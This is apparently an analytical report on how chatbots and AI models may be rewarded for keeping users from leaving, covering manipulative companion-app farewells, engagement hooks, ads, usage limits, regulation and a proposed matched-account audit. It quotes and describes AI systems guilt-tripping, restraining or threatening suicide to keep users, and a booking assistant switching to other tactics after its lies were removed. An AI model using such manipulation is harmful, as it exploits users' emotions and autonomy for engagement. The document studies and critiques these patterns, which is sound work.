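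Guilt and enjoyment didn't explain any of the increase. Participants rated their feelings after the conversation ended, so the ratings show which feelings went along with staying, not necessarily what caused it. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, gives firmer evidence about enjoyment. The curiosity hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment of continuing at about 57. The hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on the user growing attached to Jessie. Guilt might matter more to someone who had known a companion for months.

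De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message after one of the five tactics. About 75% of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST." A system that measures session length would count all these people as more engaged, including those trying to leave.

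### Longer sessions can bring users closer to quitting

After reading a short exchange from an imaginary companion app, 1,137 people rated their intent to quit. Restraint raised intent to quit from 46 to 74, emotional neglect raised it to 70, and pressure to respond raised it to 60. The curiosity hook and the suggestion that the user was leaving too soon made no measurable difference.

Restraining users kept them in the conversation about four times as long as a plain goodbye did, but also made them much more inclined to give up the app. It makes one conversation harder to end while making the service more of a burden to use, so someone might stay another minute and then delete the app the next day.

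What a system learned from these reactions would depend on its reward. Rewarding session length would favor each of the five tactics over a plain goodbye. Rewarding long-term retention would probably eliminate restraint, emotional neglect and pressure, but it would not discourage the curiosity hook. Training for retention could therefore remove the crudest manipulation and keep the most effective kind, much as mild pressure on a sales page can be more profitable than aggressive pressure.

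Participants rated the curiosity hook as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, although De Freitas and colleagues suggest that it escapes blame because people don't see it as harmful. Participants apparently noticed the trick but didn't mind it enough to quit.

These ratings can't predict how many people would leave. Even a plain "Okay. That's all for now" scored 46, and the raters each judged a single message from an app they had never used. Someone who heard "one more thing" every night might start to mind it.

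### Companions that resist a breakup

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions ended nearly every turn with a follow-up question. Some also asked repeatedly whether the user loved them, objected to the user's human partner or started arguments.

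In the most extreme case, the chatbot played a character that another user had based on someone with a mental illness in a book. When the participant tried to end the relationship, the chatbot wrote that it would kill itself if she left. She left anyway. She knew it wasn't a person, but the message frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship.

Another participant's AI boyfriend would act angry and block her, and she had to win him back. The arguments used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more. This is the study's most direct link between a companion's behavior and revenue, though it doesn't show that anyone planned it.

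Chen and Hiniker call such behavior "relationship-based deceptive patterns." They define these as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" to make users serve the product's interests instead of their own. The term also covers older tricks such as confirmshaming. A user who believes that a companion will suffer if they leave has another reason to stay. This raises the user's exit threshold, so they will put up with more before leaving, even if the companion is no better company.

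A sample of 16 can show that these things happen but not how often. The researchers recruited people through social media and contacted some who had already posted about their companions. These people may have had unusually intense experiences. Participants also chose which conversations to share. Chen and Hiniker write that the companions "are designed to hold onto their users," but they infer this from what users saw, not from the companies' instructions or training.

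Some participants valued the relationships. One autistic participant said that talking to his companion, which claimed to be autistic too, helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. Others may get the same benefit from a companion that doesn't pressure them to stay when they try to leave.

Chat logs show why rewarding a chatbot for long conversations might lead it to express romantic interest. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to be longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient. These are only correlations, and people who are already attached to a chatbot probably talk to it for longer and also elicit more of these messages.

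### Did the chatbots learn this from retention data or from fiction?

A chatbot could plead with users to stay even if it was never trained to retain them. Language models are trained on novels, scripts and online role-play, where lovers often beg each other not to go. If an app has a model play a jealous boyfriend, the model may write what that character would say in a story. The restraint message used asterisks to mark an action, as people do in online role-play.

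De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior comes from training, from developers' instructions or from something else. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) defines dark patterns in language models by their effect on users, because outsiders often can't tell whether a manipulative reply was intended.

The mix of tactics in the audit fits imitation better than it fits learning to maximize retention. The curiosity hook kept people longest and didn't make them want to quit, yet it appeared in only 16% of the manipulative replies. Emotional neglect and restraint raised intent to quit the most, and together they made up about a third. Apps that had learned to maximize retention would probably use the hook more often than the other two.

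The second piece of evidence is that Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps with any manipulative replies, even though it openly selected replies for their effect on engagement in 2023. This evidence is weaker, because Chai may have changed its system before the audit. In Chai's own experiment, rewarding replies that users didn't ask to replace increased retention more than rewarding long conversations did, and users might well want to replace a reply that ignores a goodbye.

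Even if chatbots learned to plead with departing users by imitation, selection could still make the pleading more common. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters that the apps displayed. If clingy characters hold people's attention, they could become popular and reach more users without anyone retraining the model. A company might also notice that pleading lengthens sessions and decide not to remove it.

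Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid manipulative farewells, but it doesn't show what causes them in other apps. Its developers may have chosen different instructions, a different model or different training. They also had no paid extras to sell at the time, so they had less to gain from long sessions.

Imitation probably better explains how most of these replies began. The audit is therefore weak evidence that companion apps have learned exit-margin optimization, which would require choosing replies by their effect on whether users leave. The experiments are much stronger evidence that a system rewarded for time spent would get more reward by learning to choose replies this way.

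Why a chatbot delays goodbyes also affects how its developer can fix the behavior. If the chatbot is copying fiction, telling every character to accept a goodbye might be enough. If training rewards it for keeping people talking, it may follow that instruction and find another way to delay them. The simulated booking assistant similarly switched tactics when researchers removed its lies from the training data.

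### Hooks at the end of an assistant's answer

An assistant can end any answer, not just its reply to a goodbye, with a reason to send another message. Often this is helpful. After giving someone a recipe, an assistant might offer to turn it into a shopping list. But it could also write that one mistake ruins most risottos and ask whether the user wants to know what it is, even though the recipe should have included that information. Both endings may lead to another message, so a system that counts messages would reward them equally.

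A chatbot can also end with a question out of caution. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant*, the assistant ended a reply about long-distance archery by asking whether the user was interested in a game, a story, physics or real archery. The user may find the question annoying, but their answer could change what the assistant should say.

OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's use of teasers in March 2026. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*, the company promised in its release notes that fewer responses would end with phrases such as "if you want" and "you'll never believe." Users on Reddit and other forums had complained that these endings were annoying and meant to drive engagement, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

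The forum posts suggest a limit to the finding that a curiosity hook is harmless to the company. Participants in the experiment judged one hook, while the users who posted saw teasers repeatedly. The posts can't show how many people left, or whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to write teasers to keep people talking.

A general assistant in a romantic role can apparently also put the same kind of pressure on a user as a companion app. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who was dating ChatGPT, wrote that he was tired of studying and asked how ChatGPT was doing. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life got better.

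*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 general models for this and related behavior. Its benchmark includes "engagement hooks," defined as tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. It also covers eight other behaviors, such as flattery and presenting the assistant as a replacement for human relationships. The researchers checked each model's replies to 969 opening messages, some taken directly from real ChatGPT conversations and others adapted from them.

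| Model | Share of checks that found an unwanted behavior |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models | About 60% |

These rates cover all nine behaviors, and hooks were not among the three most common. The rates also overstate what people would see in ordinary use, because the researchers chose messages that had already provoked at least one of these behaviors in older models. They are more useful for comparing models. The lowest rate fell from 27.2% for a model released in April 2026 to 13.8% for one released in September. Letting a model think for longer before answering made almost no difference. Developers can apparently reduce these behaviors considerably, but a more capable model won't necessarily show fewer of them.

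OpenAI has gone further for teenagers. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, reports that the version it launched in August for people aged 13 to 17 isn't allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Parents can also block access during set hours. Elgan argues that OpenAI could protect adults in the same way and chooses not to. Even for adults who want an affectionate chatbot, leaving it shouldn't be made unpleasant. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that the teen version's protections weren't working as promised.

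### Do companion-chatbot laws cover pressure to stay?

American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots, mainly to protect children. Twelve had passed laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in California, New York and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to direct people who express suicidal thoughts to help, but neither requirement would stop a chatbot from pleading with users to stay.

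Ten of the laws, including California's SB 243, also impose duties toward minors. Companies must generally take reasonable measures against emotional manipulation, dependency, and designs that maximize engagement, such as points and rewards. In states that ban emotional manipulation, a plea like "I need you" could be a violation. Connecticut goes further and forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. That standard could apply even if the chatbot had picked up the behavior from fiction.

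California added to its chatbot rules in September. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that developers will have to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. An auditor could test how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

New York's existing law had no special duties toward minors, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter one on October 28. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and bans twelve categories of "unsafe" features for users under 18. The restricted features include simulated emotions and flattery (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The state attorney general can sue companies that break the law, and penalties can include shutting down the chatbot. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots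 that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside and use guilt to keep the users talking, which is the emotional neglect tactic from the audit.

The curiosity hook, such as a promise of "one more thing," may be harder to regulate because it doesn't require the chatbot to simulate emotion. A rule against simulated sadness wouldn't cover it. A broader rule against designs that prolong use might, but regulators would then have to distinguish teasers from useful offers.

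The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. Most apply to systems that behave like people and sustain a relationship over time. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover chatbots that simulate human conversation, with exceptions for uses such as business. Brinsa argues that New York's new law can reach general assistants too, and that companies will have to give all users the child's version until those users prove they are adults. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer more than one way to check a user's age, including one that doesn't rely on government ID.

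Adults who have proved their age must rely mostly on general consumer law. Eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT deceived adults. De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells fit the FTC's description of dark patterns as designs that impair consumers' autonomy. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act might also cover such farewells, because it treats continuing to use a service as a consumer decision. All 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study were adults when they took part, so the new protections for minors would have covered few of the conversations they described.

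## How do ads and paid tiers change what an assistant is rewarded for?

A hook at the end of an answer may lead to another message, but whether that message makes the company money depends on the user's plan. Every answer costs the company money to compute. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee however much they use the assistant, so the most profitable subscriber is one who keeps paying and hardly uses it. On a free plan with ads, each answer is another place to put an ad. A system trained to maximize profit would therefore be rewarded for prolonging conversations on the free plan and for keeping them short on the paid one, as long as subscribers didn't cancel.

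### When is an ad worth the risk of losing the user?

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models an AI service with a free plan and an ad-free paid plan. Each time a free user asks a question, the provider chooses whether to put an ad in the answer. The user then reads the answer or goes elsewhere, perhaps to a rival assistant.

The model keeps two running totals for each user. Reading ad-free answers adds to the user's good experience, which makes them more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. Reading answers with ads adds to their ad exposure, which makes them more likely to leave for good. Both kinds of answer cost the same to produce, so the provider should show the ad when

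R × P ≥ β(W_free − W_ad)

R is what the ad earns if the user reads the answer, and P is the chance that they read it. W_free is the user's future value to the provider after an ad-free answer, W_ad is that value after an answer with an ad, and β is the discount factor.

Suppose an ad earns the provider 2 cents and lowers the chance of keeping the user by 0.1 percentage points. The ad is profitable only if the user's future value is below $20, because 0.1% of $20 is 2 cents. The expected loss is 1.5 cents if the user's future value is $15 and 2.5 cents if it is $25.

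Real ads probably drive away fewer people than this. Someone who saw one such ad a day would have about a 31% chance of leaving within a year because of the ads, whereas an extra ad every hour drove away only about 0.3% of Pandora's listeners in 21 months. If an ad lowered the chance of keeping the user by only 0.001 percentage points, showing it would be profitable unless the user was worth more than $2,000.

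Because the cutoff depends on the user, the provider shows fewer ads to people who are sensitive to them or likely to subscribe, and more to people who put up with them. Suppose a subscriber is worth $400, and a free user costs $12 more to serve than they bring in before they leave or subscribe. A user with a 10% chance of subscribing is worth $28 and sees no ad, while a user with a 5% chance is worth $8 and sees an ad. The ads would tend to go to people who can't afford to subscribe.

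An audit of ChatGPT found a similar pattern, with lower-income accounts more likely to see ads, regardless of race. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa collected 3,602 ads using 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98, so an extra $20,000 would cut them by about a third. Advertisers targeting particular customers could produce the same pattern, so the audit doesn't show that OpenAI considers who might subscribe when it shows ads.

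A paid plan can also give the provider a reason to show more ads. The main version of the model assumes that seeing ads makes people more likely to subscribe, as it did at Pandora, though an appendix assumes the opposite.

### Does competition reduce ads?

Zhang and colleagues find that stronger competition makes ad-free answers more attractive to the provider. When rivals improve, fewer people read the answers with ads, so the ads earn less. The result also depends on the assumption that competition increases the long-term advantage of ad-free answers.

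Competition protects users from ads only if it increases their chance of leaving over an ad enough to outweigh the drop in their future value to the provider. In the example, suppose a strong rival reduces the user's future value from $25 to $15 because the user will probably switch soon anyway. If the ad still lowers the chance of keeping the user by 0.1 percentage points, it now costs the provider 1.5 cents instead of 2.5, and showing it becomes profitable. But if the rival also makes users twice as likely to leave over an ad, the ad costs 3 cents and the provider should leave it out.

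The paper derives the cutoff rule and the effect of competition mathematically, but its findings about revenue and user numbers over time come from simulations, mainly of 500 invented users over 20 periods. Always showing ads earned more at first but left the provider with fewer users and subscribers. Never showing them had the opposite effect. In all eight market conditions tested, a provider that adjusted its choice to each user and question earned at least as much as one following either fixed rule.

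The model may exaggerate the harm from ads because, in it, an answer with an ad adds nothing to the user's good experience, however useful the answer is. In reality, a good recipe is still useful with an ad underneath it.

### How ads work in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, users of the Free plan and of Go, a cheap paid plan, may see them. The more expensive plans have no ads, and OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. Ads are labeled and appear below the answer, but not in conversations about sensitive topics such as health or politics.

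ChatGPT's ad program had reached 89 countries by October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads. A language model, separate from the one that writes the answer, selects candidates. The system checks each candidate for relevance and likely engagement, among other things, and an auction then sets which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.

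OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction." In a typical auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest total wins. An advertiser that bids $3 per click with a score of 0.8 has a total of 2.4, so it beats one that bids $4 with a score of 0.5, whose total is 2.0. The winner pays only the bid it would have needed to match the loser's total, which is $2.50 per click (2.0 ÷ 0.8). Weighting bids by relevance spares users some annoying ads, but they can still be shown too many relevant ones.

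According to the guide, the system is meant to "maximize both advertiser and user value," but the guide doesn't define user value. If a user has personalized ads turned on, the ads they hide or click can affect which ones they see later. Neither page mentions whether the system accounts for who stops using ChatGPT after seeing ads. If it doesn't, the auction isn't optimizing ads to stay just below the point where users leave, although the people who decide how many ads to allow might still do so using retention data.

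OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The ads run on separate systems, and ChatGPT can't see them unless the user asks about one. OpenAI also says, "We don't optimize for time spent," and promises to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

Separate systems prevent an advertiser from buying a sentence in an answer, but ads could affect how OpenAI chooses between versions of its model. Suppose one version resolves a typical question in four replies and another takes six. If every reply is equally likely to carry an ad, OpenAI earns 50% more from ads per question with the slower version. Choosing it for that reason would break the promise about time spent, but users have no way to check why OpenAI chose a version.

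In September 2025, OpenAI paid more than $1 billion for Statsig, which makes tools for A/B tests and holdouts. According to the newsletter Tech Rundown, OpenAI may have wanted the tools to find out how many ads people will tolerate before leaving. The tools could measure that, but they can also test almost any other change to a product, so the purchase is weak evidence of a plan for ads.

### How many ads do people see?

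Estimates of how often ChatGPT shows ads range from under 5% to almost half, partly because they measure different things. The firm Adthena found ads on 4.47% of US queries (Rijo, 2026, *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries*). Robinson (2026, *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*) found them on about 13% of more than 400,000 responses, ranging from 6.7% for games to 17.8% for home and garden. The firm SE Ranking studied 50,000 prompts and found ads on 25–30% of commercial queries (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*).

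Other estimates count whole conversations. Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search* estimates that about 26% of conversations on US desktop computers had an ad in June 2026. It also says the share had nearly doubled since May, but gives 26% for both months, so one of those claims must be wrong. By September, ads appeared in 47% of conversations about video games, according to *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026).

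Adthena's and Similarweb's figures could both be right, because a low ad rate per answer can produce a much higher rate per conversation. If each answer has a 4.47% chance of carrying an ad, a conversation with seven answers has a 27% chance of containing at least one.

None of these figures shows how close users are to leaving. OpenAI may not have enough advertisers to show as many ads as users would accept. In November, it signed deals with two advertising technology companies to fill unused ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

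OpenAI has released little about how users reacted to ads. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it reported that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "remained strong," but gave no numbers. OpenAI has also pointed to low ad dismissal rates, according to Search Engine Land. People who ignore an ad don't dismiss it either, so a low rate doesn't mean users like seeing ads.

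The best independent evidence comes from a working paper by Kaiser and Schulze, covered in Rijo's *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (2026). They tracked visits to 1,898 online shops as ads reached one country after another, using the EU, which didn't have ads yet, for comparison. When ads arrived, visits from ChatGPT's unpaid links fell by 6–8% relative to visits from Google search. People may have used ChatGPT less for shopping or clicked on ads instead of unpaid links. The data can't show how many people stopped using ChatGPT altogether.

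Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that, of 409 people surveyed who use AI to answer questions, 83% expected to keep using free versions with ads and 6% would switch to a paid plan. Such expectations are an unreliable guide to behavior, especially if the number of ads keeps rising.

### Avoiding ads by accepting fewer messages

People on ChatGPT's Free plan can turn off ads without paying. In exchange, OpenAI gives them fewer messages and may remove tools such as image generation and deep research. Its help page doesn't specify how many messages they lose. Go subscribers pay for the service and still get ads, and they can't use this option unless they return to the Free plan.

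The option to turn off ads in exchange for lower limits protects people who strongly dislike ads but can't afford a subscription. But OpenAI decides how unattractive that option is. Suppose a user finds ads a burden of 2 and the lower limits a burden of 3. The user will keep the ads unless their burden exceeds 3. If OpenAI tightened the limits until they were a burden of 5, it could raise the burden of ads to 5 before this user turned them off, as long as the user didn't leave ChatGPT first. No evidence shows that OpenAI has set the limits for this purpose. They may simply reflect the cost of serving people who bring in no revenue.

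When someone who doesn't see ads reaches a usage limit, ChatGPT may show a banner with two choices, "Upgrade" and "Show ads." The banner can be useful because it tells people how to continue. But people often run out of messages in the middle of a task, when switching to another assistant would mean explaining everything again, so they may accept a worse deal than they would have before they started.

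In October 2026, OpenAI announced a test of ads that appear while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image, in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Users may see several pictures from one advertiser, which disappear when their image is ready. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the test would begin in the United States later that month.

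An ad shown while the user has to wait anyway may be less of a burden than one that interrupts, but it also makes waiting more valuable to the company. If an image took 20 seconds and a new method cut that to 2, users would barely see the ad, and advertisers might not pay for it. A team judged by ad revenue would then have a reason to delay the improvement. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this, and faster images also save computing time and attract users.

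### What Google and Anthropic chose

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ads can appear above and below Google's AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, and within them in some markets. Ads also run in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, according to Southern's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (2026). SE Ranking found that ChatGPT shows ads about as often as AI Mode does.

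Anthropic has kept its Claude assistant free of ads, which removes the incentive to favor advertisers' products. But Anthropic still makes money by keeping subscribers and persuading free users to upgrade, which gives it reasons to set tight usage limits or encourage dependence. Forrester expects Claude's ad-free status to be temporary. For now, ChatGPT users who dislike ads can switch to Claude, which limits how many ads ChatGPT can show them without losing them.

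### Ads inside the answer

A sponsored recommendation inside an answer can influence people far more than an ad in a separate box. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people, who used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose a book to receive. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored and didn't tell the participants.

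When chatbots tried to persuade them, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of people using the search engine, which was hardly more than the 20% expected if sponsorship made no difference. Most people didn't notice the chatbot steering them, and labeling books as "Sponsored" didn't significantly reduce the effect. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, people detected it less than 10% of the time.

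People choosing a book may be less careful than people choosing a mortgage, and the researchers told the chatbots to promote the sponsored books. OpenAI says it doesn't allow this in ChatGPT, where the ads look more like the search placements that had little effect. Still, the experiment shows why a company might want to move ads into the answers, and why the need to retain users might not discourage this if they don't notice.

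Assistants often promote a sponsor when told to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently encouraged it. The paper itself reports that a user can defeat such recommendations in 12 models with a prompt of about 30 tokens, or a sentence or two. This helps only people who already suspect the assistant might be steering them.

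Critics doubt that ads will stay outside ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted answers to favor a product. It also notes that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote about going beyond "static messages and links." OpenAI's August announcement also mentioned exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. These remarks suggest that the format of ads may change, but they aren't evidence that advertisers influence answers now.

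### Usage limits and cheaper models

A company can also burden users by spending less on them. A usage limit saves computing power and gives people a reason to upgrade. Sending their questions to a smaller, cheaper model does the same, and people are much less likely to notice that than a limit or an ad.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it announced that ChatGPT would automatically choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and that a smaller model would take over when people reached their usage limits. Choosing the model automatically can benefit everyone, since a question about converting ounces to grams doesn't need a slow, expensive answer.

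A company could choose which model answers based on who is asking. The cutoff rule for ads also applies to savings from cheaper answers. If a cheaper answer saves 1 cent and lowers the chance of keeping a user by 0.05 percentage points, the company profits by giving it to any user worth less than $20. It also profits by giving it to a more valuable user who has too many saved chats to leave over a worse answer.

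Giving a cheaper model to users who seem unlikely to leave would be exit-margin optimization, but so far this is only a suspicion. A company's records could settle it by showing whether the system that chooses the model receives any prediction of who will leave. Outsiders can't tell from a bad answer, which could come from a cheaper model, a model update or chance.

Paid plans openly offer better models and higher limits, which is ordinary product pricing. The free plan is still more burdensome by comparison, and the company can make upgrading more attractive by improving the paid plan or by worsening the free one. Either change can increase the number of upgrades, so that number alone doesn't show which one the company made.

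### Do ads and limits pay for free access?

OpenAI's main defense is that ads let people use ChatGPT who couldn't otherwise afford it. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, it says ads help pay for the infrastructure behind the Free and Go plans. On the company's podcast, OpenAI executive Assad Awan described the alternative as a service that cuts free users off after five questions, according to an unofficial summary by Stellar Moments. For a student who can't pay for a subscription, an ad under each answer may be a small annoyance compared with the value of a long tutoring session, and many such users probably have a large surplus.

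The figures support part of this defense. Kaiser and Schulze estimate that a free user brings in about $1 a year in ad revenue, while answering that user's questions costs about $5. Ads therefore cover only about a fifth of the cost, and investors and paying customers cover the rest. Without ads, OpenAI would have to lose even more on free users, lower their usage limits or raise money elsewhere.

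But the need to cover costs doesn't determine how high the burden should be. OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40 in revenue per free user, eight times the present cost of answering their questions. Costs may rise as people use assistants for longer and harder tasks, and OpenAI also has to pay for training new models. Even so, a company that raised ad revenue per user from $1 to $40 would have to show far more ads, make each one much more valuable, or both. Kaiser and Schulze warn that the obvious way to make ads more valuable, putting them inside the answers, could make people trust ChatGPT less.

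According to Stellar Moments, OpenAI ranks users' trust first, then value to users, then value to advertisers, and revenue last. If the company follows that order, free users should share in growing ad revenue through higher limits or better models. If their limits stay the same while ads increase, the claim that ads pay for their access becomes harder to defend.

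## How could exit-margin optimization be detected in a deployed assistant?

ChatGPT users can see how many ads they get and when they reach a usage limit, but not whether someone more likely to leave gets fewer ads or a higher limit for the same questions. Retention figures don't show this either, because people stay both with an assistant that serves them well and with one that burdens them almost to the point of leaving.

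The two assistants can be told apart by how the burden changes when leaving becomes harder or easier. The table uses the same user as before, with v = 30, u = 18 and s = 5. One assistant imposes a burden of 6 on every user. The other estimates the user's exit threshold and keeps the burden 2 below it.

| Change in the user's situation | Exit threshold | Fixed burden | Burden that follows the threshold |
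|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 6 | 15 |
| The user builds up saved chats (s = 9) | 21 | 6 | 19 |
| A rival improves, and the user mentions it (u = 22) | 13 | 6 | 11 |
| Moving to a rival becomes free (s = 0) | 12 | 6 | 10 |

An assistant that optimizes the exit margin burdens the user more when leaving is harder, and less when switching becomes easier or the user credibly threatens to leave. The comparison has to use the same task, because a long-time user may bring harder questions that take more back-and-forth. Retention can't distinguish this assistant from one that doesn't optimize the exit margin, because the user stays with both.

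Real effects would probably be smaller than those in the table, because a provider that can't see individual thresholds has to avoid losing its least tolerant users. In the earlier example with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising every threshold by 0.2 raises the most profitable burden by only 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. The assistant could also respond to a threat to leave by reducing one burden and increasing another, such as showing fewer ads but flattering the user more. An audit should therefore score each kind of burden separately.

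Comparing users can detect exit-margin optimization only if the system treats them differently. A company could study who leaves, then choose one burden to impose on loyal and wavering users alike. Their accounts would look the same, and only a change over time could reveal the optimization.

### What existing benchmarks measure

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test for manipulative chatbots, has a category called "user retention." The test uses 660 prompts meant to provoke six dark patterns. The researchers wrote some by hand, had language models produce more and reviewed the results. They sent each prompt to 14 models and had three of those models judge all 9,240 replies. On average, the judges found the dark pattern being tested in 48% of replies. For user retention the figure was 77%, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

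These figures don't show that the models were trying to retain anyone. The judges had to decide whether the chatbot tried to foster a sense of friendship, and the prompts in this category all came from people asking for friendship or emotional support. In one, the user has had a terrible day, has nobody to talk to and writes, "i could really use a friend right now." A warm reply could count as user retention even if it ended by suggesting that the person call a relative. The category would not catch an assistant that held back half of a spreadsheet fix to get another message, because none of its prompts test for that.

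DarkBench's "brand bias" category is more relevant here. Its prompts ask how good chatbots are or how AI companies compare, and the judges flagged replies that favored the model's own maker. They flagged 29% of replies on average, with 64% for GPT-4 and 1% for Mistral 7B. An assistant that talks down its rivals makes the user's outside option seem worse, which raises the exit threshold. The judges weren't entirely neutral, since the Gemini judge rated Gemini models as less biased than the other two judges did. All the tested models are now old, and Kran and colleagues couldn't test them with the private instructions that companies add in their products.

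Each DarkBench prompt is a single message, but *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used four-turn conversations. It tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios in which a user wants help with something such as a purchase, a career decision or an emotional problem. GPT-4o played the user, and a version of GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation tactics. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points out of 150. Across all models, attempts to make the user dependent averaged between 2 and 3 points, and emotional blackmail averaged less than 1. Both appeared mainly in later turns, where a single-message test would miss them.

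In another experiment, Yue and colleagues gave two models hidden instructions to prioritize a particular outcome, such as steering the user toward one option, prolonging the conversation or increasing dependence. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for fostering dependence rose by 0.70, and its score for emotional blackmail rose by 0.36. When the instructions instead stressed objectivity and the user's autonomy, the two scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Neither set of instructions had much effect on how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. A company's hidden instructions can therefore considerably change how some models behave, so a model that tests well without them may still manipulate users in a deployed product.

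The simulated users in CogManip had no accounts and no rival to switch to. The scoring also relied partly on the models' private reasoning, which an outside auditor of a deployed assistant may not be able to see.

Huang and colleagues also ran a test using 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine but a later one showed an unwanted behavior, such as flattery or an engagement hook. Sixteen newer models wrote their own replies at each turn. Grok 4.7 did best, but it still showed at least one such behavior in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% of the single messages in the main benchmark. A longer conversation also gives a model more chances to fail. The researchers didn't use the companies' apps, so the models had no account history or subscription status to react to.

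No published audit has shown a deployed assistant adjusting the burden it places on users according to how likely they are to leave. Nobody appears to have run an audit designed to test for this, so the lack of findings isn't evidence that it doesn't happen. The audit of ChatGPT's ads compared accounts by income and race, and the audit of farewells on companion apps didn't compare accounts at all.

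### A matched-account audit

An auditor could test the predictions by giving many accounts the same tasks and varying only factors that affect how hard it is to leave or how likely the user is to do so. The auditor would randomly assign accounts to groups and test each account before and after the change.

| Difference between the accounts | Which should bear more, under exit-margin optimization | Precaution |
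|---|---|---|
| Two years of saved chats, or six months | The one with two years | Fill both histories with subjects unrelated to the tasks |
| A yearly plan, or a monthly plan with the same features | The yearly one | Test again just before the yearly plan renews |
| The user mentions paying for a rival assistant, or for a newspaper | The one that mentions the newspaper | Match the length and tone of the messages |
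| The user has requested an export of all chats, or has downloaded an invoice | The one that downloaded the invoice | Never mention the request in a chat |

Comparing yearly and monthly subscribers is a better test than comparing free and paid accounts. Yearly and monthly subscribers have bought the same service, but only the monthly subscriber can stop paying next month. Comparing free and paid accounts would reveal little, since companies openly give paying users more.

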